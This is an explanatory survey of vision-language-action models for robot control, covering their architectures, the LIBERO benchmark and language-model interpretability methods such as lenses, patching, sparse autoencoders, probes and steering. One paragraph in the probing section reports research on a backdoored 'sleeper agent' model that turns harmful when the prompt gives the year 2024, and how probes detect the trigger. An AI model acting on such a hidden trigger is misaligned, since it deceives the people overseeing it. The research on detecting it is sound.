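# Vision-language-action model architectures and the interpretability assumptions each one breaks

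## What a vision-language-action model is and how it controls a robot

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs commands that move a robot. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, count a system as a VLA only if it generates the control commands itself, which excludes systems where a language model just picks a skill from a ready-made list.

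A VLA's backbone is its pretrained vision-language model. The action head is whatever part turns the backbone's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) into robot commands. Roboticists call the whole network a policy, their term for any rule that maps what a robot observes to what it does next.

### From RT-2 to late 2026

The term "vision-language-action model" dates from July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google's earlier PaLM-E could generate an instruction such as "move the blue block to the left" from an image of a scene, but a second, smaller model had to turn the instruction into motion. According to Lee (2026) in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained the large one to output the motion directly. In one demonstration, the robot moved a can of Coke to a photograph of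 Taylor Swift, although she did not appear in the robot data. OpenVLA, an open model with a similar design, followed in 2024. The startup Physical Intelligence released π0 the same year. That model attached a separate module called an action expert to the backbone and could produce up to 50 commands a second.

Several much newer models were in use by late 2026. GR00T N1.7, which NVIDIA (2026) released in April under an open licence, has three billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and controls humanoid robots. NVIDIA pretrained it on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people at work, and found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours more than doubled average task completion. Physical Intelligence introduced π0.7 the same month. It has about five billion parameters, 860 million of them in the action expert (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). It folded T-shirts with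 a pair of industrial arms, although its training data included no laundry tasks with those arms, and succeeded about as often as experienced human operators using them for the first time. In another trial in the same paper, the robot got only part of the way when simply told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, but did much better when a person talked it through the steps.

In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far. A week later, *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connected an action head to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the largest backbone of the group at 552 billion parameters. But the backbone uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one token, and ScaleVLA runs only the first half of the backbone's layers.

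Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, mostly work on smaller and older models than these because they need access to the weights. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announces a hosted service that lets customers fine-tune a model and run it in the cloud, but such a service only needs to return commands to the robot, not the model's activations. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), one of the broadest interpretability studies to date, covers five VLAs with between 450 million and seven billion parameters.

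### Tokens, layers and attention

Nearly every VLA is built from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer processes a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers often thousands of entries long. A vision encoder cuts an image into small square patches and produces vectors that describe them, which serve as image tokens. A vision-language model joins a vision encoder to a language model, so that the same layers process image and text tokens in one sequence. OpenVLA, for example, feeds the output of two vision encoders into the seven-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 2.

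The row passes through a stack of transformer layers, and each layer performs two operations. Self-attention moves information between positions. For every token, the layer computes a set of weights over the tokens in the row, then adds up vectors derived from those tokens in proportion to the weights. (In most language models a token can draw only on itself and on tokens before it.) A feed-forward network then processes each position on its own. Neither operation overwrites the token's vector. Leaving out some rescaling, each one adds to it:

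h ← h + self-attention(h, vectors at the other positions)

h ← h + feed-forward(h)

The running vector h at each position is called the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, so layer 15 may still be able to use what layer 3 wrote. Much of the interpretability work on language models consists of reading or editing this vector.

Cross-attention is the same calculation between two rows of tokens. Tokens in one row gather information from the vectors of the other row, which don't change. In a VLA, tokens that represent future movements can use cross-attention to draw on the image and the instruction.

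### One control step

A language model finishes by scoring every token in its vocabulary and choosing the next one, but a robot arm needs numbers for its motors. A command for a single arm with a gripper commonly has seven numbers. The values here are illustrative, in metres and radians, and real systems differ in their units and signs.

| Number | Example value | Effect on the gripper |
|---|---|---|
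| Translation, x | 0.02 | moves 2 cm forward |
| Translation, y | −0.01 | moves 1 cm to the right |
| Translation, z | −0.03 | moves 3 cm down |
| Rotation, roll | 0 | none |
| Rotation, pitch | 0 | none |
| Rotation, yaw | 0.10 | turns about 6 degrees around the vertical axis |
| Gripper | 1 | closes |

RT-2 expressed the same seven quantities as whole numbers in a string of text. In Lee's example, "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217", the first number is a separate command that tells the robot whether to continue or stop. The next three numbers set the position, the three after that set the rotation, and the last sets the gripper.

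ScaleVLA shows how a current model computes such numbers. Suppose a simulated arm stands at a table with a bowl and a stove on it, and the instruction is "put the bowl on the stove". The vision encoder turns a picture from each camera into image tokens, and the instruction becomes text tokens in the same sequence. Twenty transformer layers process the sequence and output a vector of 5,120 numbers at each position. The backbone has another twenty layers for generating text, but Yu and colleagues stop the computation before those layers.

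The action head takes in those vectors along with the robot's state, such as its joint angles. It starts with random noise in place of 16 future commands and refines the noise into usable commands in four passes. (Other VLAs generate commands token by token or compute them all in a single pass.) The 16 commands form an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands that the model predicts at once. Each command has seven numbers, so the chunk has 112.

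The arm carries out the first eight commands in order. Then the cameras take new pictures, and the computation starts again with the same instruction. The new chunk replaces the eight unused commands.

Models predict commands in chunks largely because big networks are slow. On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated kitchens, ScaleVLA takes a median of 216 milliseconds per chunk on four high-end graphics processors, with about 70 of those milliseconds spent in the action head. At that speed, a policy that ran the network before every command would manage fewer than five commands a second. The drawback of chunks is that the arm acts on an outdated picture throughout the executed part of each one. For some two-handed tasks, ScaleVLA predicts 30 commands at a time, and the robot keeps moving while the network computes the next chunk.

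### Rollouts and demonstrations

A rollout is one full attempt at a task, from the starting scene until the robot succeeds or runs out of time. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, write the loop in two lines, where o is what the robot observes at time t, l the instruction, a the action and s the state of the world:

a(t) ~ π( · | o(t), l)

s(t+1) ~ P( · | s(t), a(t))

The policy π samples an action given the current observation and the instruction. The physics P of the scene determines the state that follows, which supplies the next observation. A rollout succeeds if the state satisfies the task's goal at any moment before the time limit, and the success rate is the share of rollouts that succeed. Because each rollout is scored only as a success or a failure, the success rate does not distinguish smooth grasps from lucky ones.

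The loop also makes robot policies harder to study than text models. If a researcher changes one activation and the gripper moves a centimetre to the left, every later image changes too. The policy may correct the error two chunks later or miss the bowl, and the researcher cannot tell which will happen from the network's output at the moment of the change.

Most VLAs learn by imitation. People steer a robot through a task many times by remote control, and the recordings pair each observation with the action the person chose. Training adjusts the network until its predicted actions are close to the recorded ones. Collecting these recordings takes a lot of labor. For RT-2, Google's workers spent 17 months steering 13 robots through more than 130,000 episodes. Developers therefore train a general model once on whatever robot data they can gather, then fine-tune it, meaning they continue training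 it on a small set of demonstrations for the robot and tasks at hand. A strong backbone can reduce the number of demonstrations needed. On one set of ten tasks, ScaleVLA reached 87.8% success with ten demonstrations per task, slightly more than the 85.6% that the same action head reached with a two-billion-parameter backbone and fifty demonstrations per task.

Imitation training scores a network only on how closely its movements match the demonstrated ones. If the layout of the table is enough to predict the next movement, the network can match the demonstrations without using the instruction.

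### LIBERO

Most interpretability studies of VLAs use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a single arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) designed it to study how robots learn a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones, and VLA developers later adopted it as a general test. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations that human experts recorded with a hand-held 3D controller. The simulator checks success with simple logical conditions. If the task is to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, the attempt succeeds and ends as soon as the drawer is open and the bowl is inside.

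VLA researchers use four suites of ten tasks each. The example tasks here follow the list in *Dynamic Mixture of Progressive Parameter-Efficient Expert Library for Lifelong Robot Learning* (2025).

| Suite | What differs between its ten tasks | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | where the right bowl stands; an identical bowl stands elsewhere | move the black bowl beside the ramekin to the plate |
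| Object | which object the arm must pick up | put the ketchup in the basket |
| Goal | only the goal; the objects and their layout stay the same | put the wine bottle on the rack |
| Long | several things at once, in tasks with more steps | put one mug on the left plate and another on the right |

The Goal suite is important for research on language because all ten of its tasks start from the same scene, so only the instruction specifies what the policy should do. In the other suites, the policy can infer much of this from the scene.

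Success rates on LIBERO have risen close to 100%. Averaged over the four suites, OpenVLA succeeds in 76.5% of rollouts, π0 in 94.2% and ScaleVLA in 96.1%. The Long suite is the hardest for all three, and OpenVLA's success rate there is only 53.7%.

### Why researchers look inside

Grant and colleagues describe a policy that puts a can of alphabet soup into a basket on command, as in its demonstrations. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, still in plain view, and gave the same instruction, the policy dropped the soup on the floor.

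LIBERO's standard test rarely exposes this kind of failure because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, its test scenes differ from the training scenes only by tiny shifts in where the objects start. With larger shifts, OpenVLA and π0 dropped from high scores to zero, and the later π0.5 did only somewhat better. π0.5 did better on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the scenes in other ways. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) cites an average of 85.7% for π0.5 on that test.

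Two different policies could score equally high on the standard test. One finds the object named in the instruction and reaches for it. The other recognises a familiar scene and replays a movement that ends where the object used to be. Moving the objects reveals a fault, but not where in the network it lies, or whether the network encoded the object's new position and failed to use it. Grant and colleagues contrast this with traditional robotics, where engineers can inspect the model of the arm and its controller because they wrote both. With a VLA, engineers can inspect only its activations, and researchers have studied those almost entirely with tools from language-model research.

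## The interpretability methods for language models and what each one assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers developed most of its current methods on language models that share one design. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes this design as a stack of blocks on a residual stream, followed by a decoding layer that predicts the next token. Researchers have since applied several of the methods to vision-language models and VLAs. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* reviews the work on vision-language models.

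Because layers only add to the residual stream, its final vector is a sum. Write h(ℓ) for the vector at one position after layer ℓ. In a model with L layers:

h(L) = h(0) + outputs of all attention operations + outputs of all feed-forward networks

The model multiplies h(L) by its unembedding matrix U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that because h(L) is a sum, researchers can divide a prediction among the components that contributed to it. If the model predicts "Seattle", they can compute how much each layer added to its score, apart from some rescaling.

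### Reading activations and weights as words

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer:

scores(ℓ) = U · h(ℓ)

The result shows which token the model would predict if it stopped at layer ℓ. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a twelve-layer model that reads "A B C A B", where the natural continuation is C. The lens might show C entering the top 20 tokens at layer 6 and ranking first at the last layer.

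The logit lens requires an unembedding matrix, U, and middle-layer activations that U can decode. Language models often fail to meet the second requirement because they apply U only to the final layer, and earlier layers may organise information quite differently. If the lens returns unrelated words at layer 6, the model may not have computed the answer yet, or it may represent the answer in a form that U can't decode.

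Two later versions try to correct for this. The tuned lens learns a matrix T and an offset b for each layer:

scores(ℓ) = U · (T(ℓ) · h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Training adjusts T and b until the lens's probabilities match those at the end of the model. This target has a drawback. A lens that learns to predict the final answer can hide the steps that lead to it, and Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips more of those steps than the original does. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, uses a derivative in place of a trained matrix. Leaving out a rescaling step:

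J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(L) / ∂h(ℓ)

scores(ℓ) = U · J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)

J(ℓ) measures how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer, averaged over many prompts and over the same and later positions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the readings from J(ℓ) were most informative at layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model.

All three lenses end with U, so they can only produce vocabulary tokens, which is a serious restriction for images. According to *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), the logit lens cannot extract low-level visual features such as position and colour.

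The same multiplication also works on weights. A feed-forward network's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

output = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + … + mₙrₙ

The vectors r₁ to rₙ are rows of a weight matrix, so they are the same for every input. The numbers m₁ to mₙ are the neurons' activations, which depend on the input. Multiplying U by one of the vectors gives each vocabulary token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens are the ones the neuron promotes most when it is active. If the top tokens for a vector were "miles", "metres" and "kilometres", a researcher would label it as promoting units of distance. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, found that single vectors often promote recognisable concepts. They used this finding to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost 50%.

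Projecting weights onto the vocabulary takes little compute because it requires no input. But it relies on the unembedding matrix as heavily as the logit lens does, and it assumes that whatever a middle layer adds to the residual stream reaches the end in readable form. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) applied this technique to VLAs.

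### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

A lens shows what a researcher can read from an activation, which may differ from what the model uses. Activation patching tests use directly. The researcher runs the model on one input, replaces an activation h with an activation h′ from another run, and lets the rest of the computation proceed:

effect = M(run with h) − M(run with h′ in place of h)

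M is a single number computed from the output, such as the score of the right token minus the score of a wrong one.

In an experiment described by Zhang and colleagues, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how a language model recalls that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They added random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they restored the original activations at one layer and position at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Restoration recovered the most probability in early feed-forward networks at the words "Space Needle" and in later attention operations at the last word of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that the model first retrieves the fact and then moves it to the position where it makes the prediction.

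This experiment requires knowing that "Seattle" is the right answer, because M is the probability of that token. It also requires each layer and position to play the same role in both runs, which they do here because the two inputs have the same words.

The choice of h′ also affects the result. Some researchers replace h with zeros or its average value, which removes information without putting anything specific in its place. If the output then stays the same, the component may still have contributed, because other components can carry the same information.

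Each patch takes a separate run of the model. In a model with 32 layers, testing the residual stream at every layer and position of a 20-token sentence takes 640 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together with a first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the slope of M at the original activation in a straight line:

effect ≈ (gradient of M at h) · (h − h′)

The gradient is the list of slopes of M with respect to each number in h. One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, produces the gradients for every activation in the network. According to Barez and colleagues, edge attribution patching, a version that scores the connections between components, needs two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

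The estimate is inaccurate where M is far from linear. Suppose M increases one for one with a single activation until that activation reaches 1, and then stays flat. The activation is 3 in the original run and 0 in the other run. Patching changes M by 1, but the slope at 3 is zero, so the estimate is 0. A refinement called integrated gradients averages the slope from 0 to 3. This average is one third, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct change of 1, but the method requires several more passes.

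Because of such errors, the estimate is best used for screening. Zhang and colleagues describe gradient methods as a quick way to screen a network before researchers run the patches, which take more compute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) applies both attribution patching and activation patching to two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.

### Attention maps

Researchers can also look at which positions a token draws on. Each layer runs several attention calculations side by side, and each of these is called a head. For positions i and j, a head computes the weight

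w(i, j) = softmax over j of ( q(i) · k(j) / √d )

Learned matrices map the residual stream at positions i and j to the vectors q(i) and k(j), which each have d entries. For each position i, the weights w(i, j) sum to 1 over j. The head adds the sum over j of w(i, j) · c(j) to the residual stream at position i, where c(j) is a vector computed from the content at position j. An attention map shows the weights w(i, j).

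In the sequence "A B C A B", some attention heads, called induction heads, put a large weight from the second B on C, the token that followed the first B. Barez and colleagues explain how this works in a small two-layer model. A head in the earlier layer copies information about the first B to the position of C, and the induction head attends to C because that information matches the second B.

An attention map labels each position with its original token, but in this example, the position labelled C also contains information about B by the second layer. Readers of the map assume that each position still represents its original token, and this assumption becomes less safe with every layer.

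They also tend to assume that a large weight means a large influence. Barez and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between attention weights and causal importance. One reason is that the weight multiplies the vector c(j) in the formula, so a large weight adds almost nothing when c(j) is close to zero.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these directions. It rewrites an activation h as a list of feature strengths a, and then rebuilds h from the list:

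a = σ(h · E + b)

ĥ = a · D + c

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

E, D, b and c are learned, and σ is a function that typically sets negative values to zero. The loss penalises differences between h and its reconstruction ĥ. It also penalises active features, with a strength set by λ, so that the SAE uses only a few features to describe each activation. Each row of D is one feature's direction.

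SAEs usually have 16 to 128 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, so an SAE for a 4,096-dimensional activation would have between 65,536 and 524,288 features. To label a feature, researchers commonly look up the passages of text on which it is most active. In one study that Zhang and colleagues describe, researchers looked for features active when a model wrote words such as "Wait" or "Therefore", and found some that appeared to represent uncertainty.

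Labelling features this way requires inputs that a person can read and compare. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* replaces the text passages with events in the robot's movement. SAE training also commonly treats the vectors at all token positions as examples of the same kind of thing, which is reasonable if every position holds a piece of text.

Even on language models, SAEs have known faults. Many features may never activate, and broad features can absorb more specific ones. More fundamentally, an SAE is trained to reproduce activations, so its features may not correspond to the steps of the model's computation. Small reconstruction errors can also add up in later layers and change the output.

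### Linear probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property y from an activation:

ŷ = w · h + b

For a yes-or-no property, the probe gives a score, and the researcher picks a threshold. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested probes on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but harmfully when it gave the year as 2024. They found a direction w from simple pairs of prompts in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. Although none of these prompts contained the trigger, prompts with the trigger scored higher along w than prompts without it more than 99% of the time.

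Probing assumes little about the architecture. It requires a fixed place to read the activation and a correct label for each example, but no unembedding matrix or target token. A successful probe shows that the information is present, though later layers may never use it. A powerful probe can even succeed by memorising noise, so researchers train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the first probe's.

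They can also remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes:

h′ = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering goes further and pushes the activation along a chosen direction v while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average activation on examples with a behaviour minus the average on examples without it. Arditi and colleagues (2024) built such a vector from requests that a language model refuses and requests it answers, and used it to make the model refuse more or less often.

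A steering vector works only if it has the same effect on new inputs as on the examples it came from, and often it doesn't. Barez and colleagues note that a vector can stop working without any error message, and that even a successful one may act through several features at once. Steering can therefore show that a direction influences behaviour without explaining how.

### The properties behind the methods

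*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper for an ICML 2026 workshop, lists seven properties of the language models these methods came from. It presents them as cautions and sorts VLAs into seven architecture types by which properties each type breaks. According to the abstract, a VLA loses two to six of the properties, depending on its design. The abstract names five of the seven: one residual stream, one unembedding matrix, homogeneous layers, a single forward pass per output, and a verifiable target token.

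Experiments on VLAs point to two more properties, which the table marks as additions. They are not meant as guesses at the two that the abstract leaves unnamed. The links to particular methods follow from the formulas above.

| Property | What it allows | Methods that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| One residual stream | A vector that one layer adds is available to all later layers and to the output | Logit lens, weight projection, steering |
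| One unembedding matrix | The same matrix turns any vector in the stream into token scores | Logit lens, weight projection |
| Homogeneous layers | A result at layer 5 is comparable with one at layer 20 | Logit lens, attention maps, any layer-by-layer comparison |
| A single forward pass per output | Each activation belongs to exactly one output | Activation patching, attribution patching |
| A verifiable target token | One score measures how right the output is | Activation patching, attribution patching |
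| Positions that researchers can treat alike (addition) | Researchers can pool activations from the whole sequence | SAEs, probes, steering |
| An output that researchers can judge without acting it out (addition) | Testing an intervention takes only the computation of the output | Activation patching, steering, tests of SAE features |

A robot command shows why a target token matters. The next word is either "Seattle" or it isn't, but a gripper can reach a bowl along many paths, and a command that differs from the recorded one by a centimetre may work just as well. A researcher can still define M as the distance between two commands, but that doesn't measure whether the command became worse.

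Repeated passes also complicate patching. ScaleVLA refines its commands in four passes, so each layer of its action head produces four activations per chunk. A researcher has to decide whether to patch one or all four, a choice that doesn't arise when a language model predicts a single token.

The case for adding token positions is that a single VLA sequence can contain image patches, words and measurements of the robot's joints. Grant and colleagues found that averaging activations across positions destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though the reconstructions looked good.

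The other addition concerns how easily an intervention can be tested. A person or a program can mark a language model's answer as soon as the model has written it. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* points out that testing interventions on a VLA requires resource-intensive rollouts.

When a property is missing, the methods usually still produce what the abstract of the *Hitchhiker's Guide* calls "numerically plausible outputs". U can be multiplied by any vector of the right length, and softmax turns any list of scores into probabilities, so a researcher who applies the logit lens to an activation unrelated to words will still get a ranked list of words. Similarly, an SAE will find features in almost any collection of vectors, and patching will return an effect for any M.

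### Disputes on language models

*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) says results from language models are hard to transfer to VLAs partly because of mixed inputs and outputs and designs that combine transformers with diffusion, which gradually refines noise into an output. But several problems also arise in language models, including the mismatch between middle layers and the unembedding matrix, and the gap between the information a probe can read from a model and the information the model uses.

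Researchers also disagree about what counts as an explanation. Barez and colleagues observe that interpretability work often takes for granted how an understandable description corresponds to causes inside the network. Several descriptions may fit the same experiments. In their example, small networks had learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the ways of rearranging a set of objects. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) explained the learned algorithm with one branch of group theory. Stander and colleagues (2024) argued that this was incomplete and proposed another explanation, and Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that both were incomplete. These networks were far smaller than any VLA, and their task had a precise mathematical definition.

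Sutter and colleagues (2025) showed that researchers can match a proposed explanation even to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, if they allow a complex enough mapping between the two. This is a reason to prefer linear probes and to test any new method on an untrained network.

Language models are also moving away from the design that the methods assume. Many now use a mixture of experts, in which each layer sends a token through only a few of its many feed-forward networks. Patching one layer can change which networks later layers select, so the measured effect may come partly from the patched information and partly from the change in routing. ScaleVLA's backbone also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so patching it would probably raise the same problem. Diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at a time over several passes, have no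 single next token to measure.

A method that fails on a VLA may already fail on its backbone, the vision-language model it was trained from. Researchers can check by running the method on that original model. For example, if the logit lens returns unreadable words in the middle layers of both OpenVLA and the original model, the robot training is not the cause. If the words are unreadable only in OpenVLA, the robot training is the more likely cause.

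## Six ways of joining a vision-language model to an action generator

VLAs that start from similar backbones can differ in most of the properties that interpretability methods rely on, because developers convert the backbone's activations into robot commands in several ways. This section sorts VLAs into six types by how they make that conversion. The grouping isn't standard, and other researchers divide the field differently.

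- Token-by-token models produce an action as discrete tokens, one after another (RT-2, OpenVLA, π0-FAST).
- Parallel regression models compute a whole chunk of continuous commands in one pass (OpenVLA-OFT).
- Layer-coupled expert models add an action expert, a second transformer that reads the backbone layer by layer (π0, π0.5, SmolVLA).
- Separate action transformer models run the backbone first. A diffusion transformer, which turns noise into an output over repeated passes, then reads the finished features through cross-attention (GR00T).
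- Encoder-fed models feed encoded images and text as tokens into one transformer that also generates the actions (X-VLA).
- Unified denoising models use one transformer that refines action tokens over several passes or mixes several ways of decoding (DFM-VLA, HybridVLA).

### From camera images to tokens

Most VLAs begin with a pretrained vision encoder. π0.5 uses SigLIP alone, a 400-million-parameter encoder that learned from images paired with text. OpenVLA combines SigLIP with DINOv2, which learned from images without text. Both encoders process each image patch, and the model joins their two vectors end to end (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024). A small projector network then maps the joined vector to the width of the language model. A 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 256 image tokens.

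Kim, Pertsch and colleagues credit DINOv2 with better spatial detail. In their early tests, a backbone that combined DINOv2 with SigLIP beat LLaVA by about ten percentage points, though the two backbones may differ in other ways too. They also found they had to keep training the encoders on robot data, whereas vision-language models often perform better when their encoders are frozen. An interpretability result about the original SigLIP may therefore not hold for OpenVLA's copy.

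Image tokens don't always correspond to patches. Kawaharazuka and colleagues describe modules that compress an image into a fixed number of learned tokens, each of which can draw on the whole picture. An attention map over such tokens can't be laid over the image directly. In other designs, the instruction alters the image tokens before they reach the backbone. One version of OpenVLA-OFT, built for a two-armed robot, averages the instruction's word vectors and computes two vectors γ and β from the average. It then changes the visual features F inside each block of the vision encoder:

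F̂ = (1 + γ) · F + β

The multiplication is entry by entry, with the same γ and β for every patch.

DFM-VLA uses discrete image tokens instead. Its tokenizer replaces each small region of the image with the closest entry in a learned codebook, so the image becomes a sequence of codes, much like text. A backbone could also do without a separate encoder or tokenizer, although none of the systems described below does. A single matrix would map each patch of pixels to a vector, and the transformer's first layers would have to detect edges and objects. In most of those systems, much of the visual processing happens before the backbone's residual stream begins, so studying only that stream misses it.

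### Token-by-token models

OpenVLA's backbone, Llama 2, has 32 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide, according to *ROCKET* (2026). OpenVLA has no separate action head. Its developers reassigned each of the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary to a bin, a small range of values.

Each of the seven numbers in a command has its own 256 bins, which equally divide the range of its training values after the lowest and highest 1% are excluded. If the remaining forward movements ranged from −2.56 to 2.56 centimetres, for example, each bin would be 0.2 millimetres wide. The exclusions prevent a few extreme movements in the data from making every bin wider.

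The model predicts the seven tokens in order. With o for the images, l for the instruction and z₁ to z_M for the action tokens, it factorises their probability as a language model does:

p(z₁, …, z_M | o, l) = p(z₁ | o, l) · p(z₂ | o, l, z₁) · … · p(z_M | o, l, z₁, …, z_M₋₁)

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the demonstrated action. Generating a command takes seven passes through the language model, one for each factor. Each pass can use the image, the instruction and the action tokens generated so far. The loss treats the tokens as unrelated categories. If the correct bin is 128, the loss is the same whether the model puts the remaining probability on bin 129 or bin 20, even though choosing 129 would barely change the robot's movement.

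The main drawback of this design is that it is slow. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured 0.24 seconds per command on a data-centre graphics processor. A chunk of eight commands would need 56 passes through the model.

Binning also makes fast movements hard to learn. Pertsch and colleagues showed this in *FAST* (2025) with a toy problem. They trained a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four given points, and sampled the curve at 25 to 800 positions. The curve was equally complex each time, but the error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the model just repeated its first value. At high rates, neighbouring values are almost equal, so each new token carries little information and the model learns little from predicting it.

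Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses a chunk before the model sees it. For each of the seven numbers, it first describes the movement over H time steps as a sum of slow and fast waves, using the discrete cosine transform. Leaving out a scale factor:

C(j) = sum over t of a(t) · cos(π · j · (t + ½) / H)

Here a(t) is the value at step t, counted from zero, and C(j) is the strength of wave j. A smooth reach needs only the first few waves. FAST multiplies each C(j) by 10 and rounds it, which reduces the strengths of most of the faster waves to zero. It then lists the strengths of the slowest waves for all seven numbers, then those of the faster waves. Finally, it applies byte-pair encoding, a text-processing method that gives frequent combinations their own token, with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. Every step except the rounding is reversible, so the robot can recover a close copy of the chunk.

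| Robot data | Commands per second | Tokens per second of movement with binning | With FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One arm, clearing a table | 20 | 140 | 28 |
| Two arms, folding shirts | 50 | 700 | 53 |

π0-FAST applies this tokenizer to PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about three billion parameters. It still predicts the tokens one by one and takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement on a consumer graphics card. A FAST token can stand for wave strengths from several of the seven numbers at once, so changing one token may alter the movement throughout that second. Unlike an OpenVLA token, it has no simple label such as "slightly left".

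Newer tokenizers learn more of the compression from data. *ActionPiece* (2026) describes several that train an encoder to turn movements into discrete codes and a decoder to turn the codes back into movements. One of them, OAT, orders its tokens from coarse to fine.

### Parallel regression models

OpenVLA-OFT keeps OpenVLA's vision encoders and Llama 2 backbone but changes how the model produces actions. Kim, Finn and Liang append empty action tokens to the input, one for each number to be predicted. They also let each position attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so every action token can use the image, the instruction and all other action tokens. For a chunk of eight commands with seven numbers each, the model fills 56 positions in a single pass.

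A small network then takes the final activations at those positions and outputs continuous numbers. It replaces the unembedding matrix, so the model no longer scores vocabulary tokens when it acts. Training minimises the L1 loss, the average absolute error over K commands with D numbers each:

loss = (1 / (K · D)) · sum over k and d of |â(k, d) − a(k, d)|

where â is the prediction and a the demonstrated value. Unlike the loss on tokens, this one rewards near misses. Its weakness is that the model can give only one answer. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass a cup 5 centimetres to the left and half 5 centimetres to the right. Any prediction between the two has the same average error of 5 centimetres, including one straight into the cup. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) describes this output as a point estimate, in contrast to a distribution over several good actions.

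This weakness hardly shows on LIBERO. With one camera, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 95.3% of rollouts, against 76.5% for the original OpenVLA. Adding a wrist camera and the robot's joint state raises success to 97.1%. Kim, Finn and Liang tested the changes one at a time. Predicting chunks of actions in parallel, still as discrete tokens, brought the success rate to 90.2%, so most of the gain came before the switch to continuous numbers. The final version produces about 110 commands a second with one camera, compared with about four for OpenVLA.

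A diffusion version succeeded 95.4% of the time, practically the same as regression, but took 1.9 seconds per chunk with 50 passes. LIBERO's demonstrations may be too uniform to need a model that can represent several answers.

### Flow matching

The GR00T models, X-VLA, π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA all generate actions by flow matching. During training, the developer takes a demonstrated chunk A, draws a chunk of random noise ε of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

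A(τ) = (1 − τ) · ε + τ · A

The straight path from noise to action has the velocity A − ε. A network v sees the mixture, the value of τ and the observation o, and learns to predict this velocity:

loss = average of ‖v(A(τ), τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

To act, the model starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted velocity in N equal steps, a procedure called Euler integration:

A ← A + (1/N) · v(A, τ, o), with τ = 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, (N − 1)/N

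If one number in the chunk starts as noise at −0.50 and its demonstrated value is 0.10, the velocity is 0.60. With four steps and a constant velocity, the number goes from −0.50 to −0.35, −0.20, −0.05 and 0.10. In practice the prediction changes from step to step, because training with a squared error teaches the network to predict the average velocity over all demonstrations that fit its input. At first, when the chunk is pure noise, this average includes paths on both sides of the cup. Once the mixture is closer to the left-hand paths, the average shifts towards those demonstrations.

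Diffusion models depend on repeated passes for the same reason. Kim, Finn and Liang's diffusion version succeeded in 91.1% of rollouts on LIBERO's Long suite with 50 passes, 90.0% with five, and 0% with one.

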